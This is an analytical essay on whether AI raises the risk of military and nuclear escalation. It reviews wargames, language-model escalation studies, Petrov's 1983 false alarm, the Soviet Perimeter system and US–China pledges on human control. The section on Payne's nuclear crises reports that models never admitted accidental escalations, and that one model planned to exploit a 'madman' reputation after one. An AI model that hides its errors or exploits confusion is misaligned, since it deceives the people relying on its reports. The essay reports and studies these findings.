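RAND's 2020 wargame was set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

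Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published a move-by-move account of a wargame. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on its AI's instructions. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

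China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets and declared victory after they withdrew with casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

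Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. The first human deaths ruled that out and, she said, "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves points more clearly to two other causes. First, the one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what China's AI was trying to achieve. Second, China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, so each step seemed low-risk until the other side responded by sinking a crewed submarine. People made that decision deliberately, after Japan and the United States had concluded that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

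RAND also compared how the two sides divided the work between people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put machines in the line of fire. RAND considers this arrangement less likely to escalate, and less damaging when somebody miscalculates. China let AI make many decisions but still exposed crews to attack, which is the most dangerous combination. However, the safer arrangement put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage, because China chose when to escalate and they could only react.

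Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. If a ship will fire without waiting for its captain, the threat does not depend on the captain's willingness to give the order. But if a rival misses the signal, as China may have done during the exercises, the autonomous setting deters no one and still makes the ship more likely to fire by mistake.

A single game can reveal a chain of events that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely that chain is. The RAND game also relied on guesses about how the machines would behave, because neither China nor the United States had such forces in large numbers. RAND had no matching game with ordinary forces, so it couldn't rule out that the same players might have gone to war without any AI. Lin-Greenberg, by contrast, could compare teams that lost a drone with teams that lost a crewed plane.

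War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for wargames to be run like experiments and repeated enough to "move beyond anecdote". Language models make repetition easier because they can play continuously, but the article warns that AI players need to be calibrated before anyone relies on them.

### The first games between language models

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the rules in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attacks. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each simulation ten times.

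The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, with one model playing all eight countries in each game. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers found no pattern that would predict the sudden jumps in escalation. In rare cases, the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer.

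Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had models and national-security experts play a US–China crisis in which an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The game offered no nuclear options. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* only that models can be more aggressive. The more cautious summary is fairer because the answers of people and models overlapped considerably.

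Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with human experts is still valuable because the later studies described here don't include one.

### How much can instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, tried to make the models in Rivera's game escalate less, using methods that a staff officer without technical training could apply. They used the version of the game that starts without a crisis and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries. They expected it to escalate easily because it had less safety training than the models that Rivera and colleagues had used. They reasoned that methods that worked on this model should also work on better ones.

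They first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Then they returned it to 1 and tried three short additions to the roughly 1,800-word instructions. One summarised research on escalation in 50 words or less. The other two told the model to think privately before acting, one about how to pursue its aims without provoking unwanted reactions and the other about how to de-escalate. They ran each version for ten games.

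| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about avoiding unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model facts about escalation barely helped, but having it plan for de-escalation more than halved its escalation score. Lowering the temperature worked because it keeps a model closer to its most likely answer, which was apparently milder than the alternatives. If a model's most likely answer were a missile strike, the same setting would make it choose strikes more often.

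With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks fell to zero, but this could be chance. The baseline games averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across all ten games. If they all came from one game, only one baseline game in ten had a nuclear war. At that rate, another ten games with the baseline instructions would have a 35% chance of containing no nuclear war.

The countries also kept escalating with the de-escalation instruction, though less than without it. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it, a reduction of 42%, compared with 57% over the whole game.

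Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they tested only one model and, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could score very well. And if reading fewer than 50 extra words can make a model calmer, reading other text of similar length may make it more aggressive.

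### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in longer and more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

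On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or went above it. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The following table counts a game between two copies of a model as two appearances, so each model has 14:

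| Model | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, both by accident |

The middle column overstates how often models used nuclear weapons. Two of the actions ranked above the limited strike are threats against cities, which Payne places higher than an actual strike on a military target. The figures also include actions that the game itself made more severe.

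GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached the level of a limited strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

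The models could also misjudge each other. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. In one of those games, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a misleading guide to how it would act as the deadline approached.

The accidents in Payne's games bear most directly on miscalculation. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

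Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars started this way. In one, it had chosen nuclear strikes on military targets inside the disputed territory, and the game turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population. In the other, it had chosen a final warning, which the game also escalated to all-out war.

No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the game prompted models to consider doing so. Opponents read the accidents as evidence of aggression or bad character. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. After an accident in a game against a copy of itself, Gemini wrote that it would use its new "madman" reputation to secure its gains.

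No model in these games admitted an error. That is worrying for anyone who hopes AI advisers would help clear up a mistake, although a real government may doubt such an admission when it receives one. The result comes from one set of rules, under which a frightening reputation could help a model win. Real governments sometimes have better reasons to be honest, as Ukraine did when it apologised to Finland for its stray drones. The number of accidents in the games is not evidence about real systems, because Payne set the rate himself.

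### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, had the models act as advisers instead of leaders. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model had to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

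The researchers put different countries into each scenario and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and attacks together made up 8% to 23% of answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, the lowest and highest respectively. Choosing options at random would have produced 40%.

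The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model has a one in five chance of recommending a nuclear threat in some crisis, an officer who asks three times has a 49% chance of seeing that advice at least once. Two headquarters with identical software could therefore brief their commanders differently about the same event.

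Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving five matching answers for 72% of the prompts, but it also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

The researchers added one sentence to the question saying that the country's survival was at stake and another saying that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. This partly confirms the worrying side of Elbaum and Panter's result, since a few alarming words changed the advice from some models.

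The country being advised made a larger difference. Averaged over all eight models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

### Why do the results differ?

A reader could take Payne's games as proof that language models reach for nuclear weapons and the benchmark as proof that they almost never do. Both included GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The designs differ in several ways:

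| Design | Role of the model | Choices | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-country games | Runs a country for 14 days | 27 actions | Points for escalation, none for success |
| Payne's crises | Leads a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 30 actions, including eight concessions | Victory through territory |
| Nuclear benchmark | Gives one piece of advice | Five options, one without escalation | No right answer |

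The gap arises partly because Payne's most striking figure is based on whole games, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. A model that rarely chooses a nuclear attack can still do so in many games if it makes many decisions in each one. An average game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, and the two players made 31 choices in total. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one.

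The rest of the gap is real but smaller than it looks. Payne counts 28 choices at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike before the last turns of the games. If both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658, or about 11%. That is several times the benchmark's rate for nuclear attacks, but it is an upper limit and includes threats.

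Payne's rules help explain the rest. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won outright. The models did not see the numerical values assigned to the actions, but they could see which side gained territory. The benchmark, by contrast, did not reward models for recommending force.

Some of Payne's prompts also strongly encouraged attack. In the first-strike scenario, the briefing warned that the enemy might launch within hours and that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". This wrote an extreme form of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack into the instructions. Other scenarios warned that a country that backed down would lose its allies, so it is less surprising that no model made concessions.

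But the prompts did not fully determine how the models behaved. When Claude played the first-strike scenario against Gemini, it noted significant gaps in its intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, accepted the scenario's warning and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

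The actions a simulation offers can even reverse a finding. An earlier study by Jensen and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found that models in 400 foreign-policy scenarios were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, however, the United States had the lowest share of nuclear options. Both results can be true if models associate American power with conventional force and North Korea with nuclear threats.

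Newer models have not consistently escalated less. GPT-4-Base was probably more violent than its contemporaries because it was not trained with human feedback, but Payne's models had far more training than any that Rivera and colleagues used and still launched nuclear strikes in most games. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which could behave differently in such crises.

### From simulated crises to real ones

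None of the language models in these studies controlled a weapon. An autonomous drone selects targets by comparing sensor data with a list, not by weighing its country's reputation, so GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline doesn't show whether a drone will mistake a fishing boat for a warship or carry on after a recall order. The language models also played in turns or days, with no real-time pressure to respond, so their games can't test the risk of a flash war. RAND did consider machine speed, but the machines in its study were hypothetical.

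A staff tool is closer to what Jensen and colleagues tested, though they warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model. The larger difference is that the benchmark gives the model a description of the crisis and measures what it recommends, while the chatbot in the incident with the Chinese ship got a fact wrong. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot recommended force. A model could recommend restraint in every scenario and still wrongly tell an analyst that a cargo ship is carrying nuclear components.

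A person also has to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. The benchmark included no officers, and in the automation bias experiment most cadets kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Even if a model recommends a nuclear threat in 23% of its answers, a government that uses it will not necessarily make such threats more often.

How simulated stakes affect a model is also uncertain. A story about rival superpowers with dramatic leaders may prompt dramatic moves, and a model that had reason to believe the crisis was real might refuse to take part. Or it might behave the same way, since it receives only text in either case. Human players risk nothing in a wargame either, but researchers can compare their choices with those of leaders in real crises, while no record of real crisis decisions exists for language models.

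The studies support a warning to armed forces that tests in one role, with one wording and one run, are a poor basis for trusting such systems in a crisis. A buyer who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have considered it restrained, perhaps too restrained, and would have badly misjudged how it behaved with one. Asking each question once would have missed much of DeepSeek's instability, since 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts where it gave non-nuclear answers on other runs.

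The evidence is weaker that an AI adviser would mistake a rival's accident for a deliberate attack. Payne saw this repeatedly, but only in one game design and with three models. People make the same mistake, so it would matter most if models made it more often than people do or persuaded officers who would otherwise have had doubts. None of these studies measured either effect.

The simulations also cannot show that AI advisers would make war more likely than human advisers would. The only direct comparison between models and experts used old models and found a large overlap between the two. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving their scenarios to human experts next. This would show whether people suggest nuclear threats less often than the models do, and whether people give the same answer when asked again.

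## Could such an error lead to nuclear use?

No government is known to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, but an AI error could still contribute to their use in three ways. Warning software could report a nuclear attack that isn't happening. AI systems in a conventional war could seem to threaten a country's nuclear forces or the links its leaders use to command them. Or a state could set up a launch procedure that goes ahead without its leaders, leaving them no chance to correct a mistake.

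### A false warning of attack

A false warning begins when a satellite or radar picks up something unusual and software labels it a missile. A watch officer passes the warning to senior commanders, who take it to the country's leader. Under a policy called launch on warning, the leader may then retaliate before any missiles land. A government that waits for explosions before retaliating avoids most of this danger, because no explosions follow a false warning, but it risks losing weapons and leaders to a real attack.

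Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut that to less than ten minutes.

The best-known false warning came in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The computers behind Oko, a new system of warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

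Petrov said in later interviews that he expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which could have confirmed the launches, showed nothing. He decided that the warning was false, though he later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

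Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that he did not report the warning up the chain of command. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that he reported a malfunction, which matches Petrov's own account. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Nobody can test that, and his superiors would also have had to weigh a warning of five missiles against radars that showed nothing.

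A later officer might lack the knowledge that made Petrov doubt the warning. Someone who has watched a warning system work correctly for 20 years has less reason to suspect it. Horowitz also worries that a government with great faith in its software might employ fewer watch officers, or none. Petrov's main argument was not foolproof either, because an enemy trying to kill a country's leaders might fire only a few missiles.

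A false warning can also come from the data analysts choose, even when no sensor fails. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a decision-support program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on a 1990 US intelligence review, write that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that the US was aggressive. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

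### Learning from attacks that never happened

Warning software that uses machine learning needs examples of what it should detect. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software largely on simulated ones. Test flights and space launches provide real data on single rockets, but the designers have to guess what the sensors would pick up if hundreds of missiles rose together while an enemy jammed the satellites and sent false signals.

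Recognition software trained on synthetic radar images often does worse on real ones, but its developers can measure the difference. Engineers building a system to detect nuclear attack have no real attack to test it on. They can count its false alarms in peacetime, but have no way to measure how often it would miss an attack.

Even the false-alarm record is limited evidence. If a system runs for 40 years without a serious false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident only that such alarms happen less than about once every 13 years on average. By then they will have replaced much of the software. Simulators also include only the problems their designers thought of, so they would omit sunlight on high clouds if no designer had considered it. As on the quiet sea border, real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm in peacetime will be false, even if the software is very accurate.

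AI could also make warning safer. Horowitz points out that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think. If they have ten minutes and their staff need five to assess a warning, software that does the work in one minute leaves nine minutes for the decision instead of five. Better software might also dismiss the kind of reflection that caused Oko's false alarm. The extra time improves safety if leaders use it to check the warning against a second kind of sensor, but not if they treat a faster warning as a reason to launch sooner.

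### When conventional systems seem to threaten nuclear forces

Most nuclear powers try to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To do this, they often hide weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. AI makes it easier to search for both, even when its users have no nuclear purpose.

Suppose the two neighbours on the disputed border have nuclear weapons and are already fighting a conventional war. One sends drones to find the other's ordinary missile launchers, and its software combines video, satellite images and radio signals to follow every large military vehicle. Some of those vehicles carry nuclear missiles. Their owner sees drones following them and cannot tell whether the enemy knows the vehicles are nuclear launchers. If a drone then misidentifies one as an ordinary launcher and destroys it, the owner may conclude that the enemy has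 begun a campaign against its nuclear forces.

The owner could respond by scattering its remaining launchers, adopting launch on warning, or letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each step protects the weapons but makes a mistaken launch more likely. In the worst case, the owner fires because it expects to lose its weapons otherwise, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

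An attack on communications could have the same effect. Some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, so a strike meant to silence an army headquarters could also cut leaders off from their nuclear forces.

A successful attack on hidden nuclear forces would be much harder than people who fear one may think. An attacker has to find all the launchers at about the same time, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes. Even if the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it would have only a 36% chance of destroying them all. Submarines would be even harder to attack, because underwater drones have limited power, communicate poorly through water and would need support from very large numbers of sensors.

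These difficulties should make an attacker hesitate, but they may not reassure the defender, which doesn't know how good the enemy's software is. Its leaders could start to doubt their second-strike capability years before anyone could destroy it.

The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) asserts that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Indian officers denied at the time that they had hit a nuclear site. If the editorial is right, Pakistan did not respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring, though it reveals little about how close Pakistan came to using them.

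### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system during the Cold War. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Officials turned the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
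3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

In his 2026 article, Horowitz gives a somewhat different version. He writes that most accounts suggest Perimeter notified the General Staff and waited for a response, and that if none came, it gave launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack. He adds that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is less cautious, stating that Moscow "actually deployed" it.

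The risk of error depends most on how much choice the last person had. An officer in a bunker could refuse to launch, so the system described in the numbered steps was only partly automatic. But that officer would by definition have been cut off from the leadership and would have had little information beyond the machine's report that a nuclear weapon had exploded, whereas Petrov could at least check the radars.

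A mistaken launch through Perimeter would have required a false report of an explosion, a broken communications link and an officer who obeyed. Requiring all three is safer than relying on one sensor, but the failures might share a cause, since a heavy conventional bombardment can shake the ground and destroy communications at once. If an enemy had already cut the link in a conventional war, a false sensor reading and an obedient officer would have been enough for a launch.

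A leader who is sure that their country will retaliate even if they are killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have made leaders in Moscow less likely to order a hasty launch, while adding a small risk of a launch they never ordered.

### Who would take the risk?

Horowitz held a senior Pentagon post for emerging technology from 2022 to 2024. He thinks that whether governments use AI dangerously in nuclear forces depends on how closely their trust in the technology matches its real performance, and on how sure they are that they could retaliate after an attack.

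Trust and performance tend to diverge over time, in his account, and pass through three stages:

- **Automation bias.** People expect more of a new technology than it can deliver. Armed forces that field it at this stage may rely on faulty software for warning, or take chances in a crisis because they overrate their ability to track the enemy. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage.
- **Trust gap.** Disappointment or accidents lower expectations while the technology keeps improving. Officers may now ignore good software, including software that correctly identifies a warning as false.
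- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

The danger is therefore greatest when software works well enough for governments to deploy it but still has serious faults. Governments don't deploy a system that plainly doesn't work, and a very reliable one causes few accidents. Horowitz also acknowledges that a small trust gap may be useful in missile warning, because a slightly suspicious officer is more likely to catch an error.

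Horowitz's claim about retaliation concerns which governments will accept these faults. As an invented example, suppose one country thinks it could retaliate after 95% of possible first strikes, and another thinks it could do so after only 40%. If an automatic launch system raised both figures to 99%, the secure country would gain four percentage points and the insecure one 59. Both would run the same risk of an accidental launch, but the insecure country would have much more reason to accept it. This is why Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

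If a rival's AI gets better at finding mobile nuclear launchers, the country that owns them becomes less sure it could retaliate after a first strike, which gives it a reason to automate launch.

Horowitz's evidence for the three stages comes mostly from other technologies. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to repeating rifles that already worked well. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. As evidence of overconfidence, he cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a 2009 Air France crash, and his own experiment with Lauren Kahn, in which people who knew a little about AI relied on it most.

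In discussing second-strike confidence, Horowitz contrasts American caution about uncrewed nuclear weapons systems with Russian interest in them. A US Air Force commander said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz notes that people dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

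The Russian case fits Horowitz's theory less well than it first appears to. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so it should be fairly sure of its second strike. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed systems to its conventional military weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is reasonable, but it is a different cause from doubt about its second strike. North Korea and Pakistan would be better tests, but he offers no evidence that either has automated more than other nuclear powers.

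Horowitz acknowledges the lack of direct evidence. Armed forces are too early in putting AI into nuclear systems for anyone to measure the effect, and he writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". His graph of the three stages is illustrative, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. No one knows how long each stage will last. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research, a forecast that has already proved too long. Faster progress could shorten the dangerous stage, or it could put new software into service before officers have learned the limits of the old software.

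### Would a government let a machine decide?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to AI, now or later, mainly for political reasons. Leaders are confident in their own judgement, and launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed to hand that decision to a computer would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

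Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, since nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance and AI is more useful for finding small, moving ones. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. Horowitz adds that armed forces test their systems strictly and that leaders want to keep control over escalation.

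These are strong reasons to doubt that a living leader would let software decide when to launch. They are weaker against a system like Perimeter, which takes over only when the leader may be dead, because a leader who builds one extends their power past their own death. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US version in 2019, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons might leave too little time for a human response.

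AI Frontiers and Horowitz also draw opposite conclusions about dictators. Horowitz thinks an autocrat who fears that officers might refuse an order could welcome machines that would obey. Both could be right, because a dictator might automate every step after the order but still insist on giving it personally. That would leave no officer like Petrov to question a leader who acted on a false warning.

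Leaving the decision to humans does not remove the danger, as AI Frontiers also argues. It predicts that AI will make nuclear war more likely by intensifying arms races, giving leaders false information and shortening the time they have to respond. AI already helps inform nuclear commanders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large streams of data.

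### Automated threats

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent, much as players in RAND's wargame switched their systems to more autonomous settings. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that having a computer carry out such a threat could make it more believable. They compare this to a driver who throws away the steering wheel while speeding towards another car, so that only the other driver can swerve.

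Surveys in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. All respondents read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin, then an explicit nuclear threat. Either humans would control the launch, or AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack.

In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. About 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when a human would decide. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, described the computer's control in milder terms. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

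The researchers then surveyed 117 members of the British parliament, who read both explicit versions:

| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

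Automation made these politicians slightly more willing to back down, and about nine percentage points fewer would support crossing the red line. But it did not make them significantly more likely to believe the threat or to fear an accident. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that, in the surveys, automated threats "were more credible" and made people more willing to back down. That summary is accurate for the public but too strong for the politicians, whose opinions matter more in a crisis. The original study is worded more carefully and describes the incentive to automate as "somewhat limited".

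The scenario also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because it stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent cannot see whether software or a person controls a missile. If the opponent doubts that the launch is automated, the government that automated it has taken on the danger without gaining the advantage.

Because the computer in the scenario launches when it detects conventional aircraft or missiles, an ordinary misreading like those in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases could start a nuclear war that no one in Moscow chose.

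### The 2024 US–Chinese statement

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping addressed part of this problem when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the two leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of AI carefully.

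Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement. It rules out automated launch in principle but does not define human control or provide any way to check it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who launched because of a false warning from AI would have complied with it, and so would a country whose drones were hunting the other's mobile launchers. The US government's own 2022 policy went further, requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it.

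For some time the two governments did little to build on it. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but no further talks had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

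The closest thing to a renewal came at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is right, the understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, although he did not mention them in the reported remarks. But Bessent described it both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and as covering only major operations, which would exclude a patrol drone's attack on one boat. Human involvement is also a weaker condition than human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

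On the same day as the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments.

Britain and France have also promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, bringing Horowitz's list to four of the nine nuclear powers. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not on his list, and neither are North Korea and Pakistan. He expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign such a promise, because they would be giving up a system they think they may need.

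## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and where do they fall short?

A safeguard that works against a software fault may be useless against a false report or a neighbouring state that acts out of fear. For example, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, like the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, does not stop a patrol drone from acting on a faulty map.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Main weakness |
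|---|---|---|
| The drone leaves its zone or patrols for too long | Limits on area, time and targets, with a second source to check its position | Safety margins shrink the area it can defend |
| Nobody can recall it | Permission to fire that expires unless headquarters renews it | An enemy can disarm the drone by jamming |
| It misreads a boat | Staged testing in realistic conditions | Tests miss rare situations |
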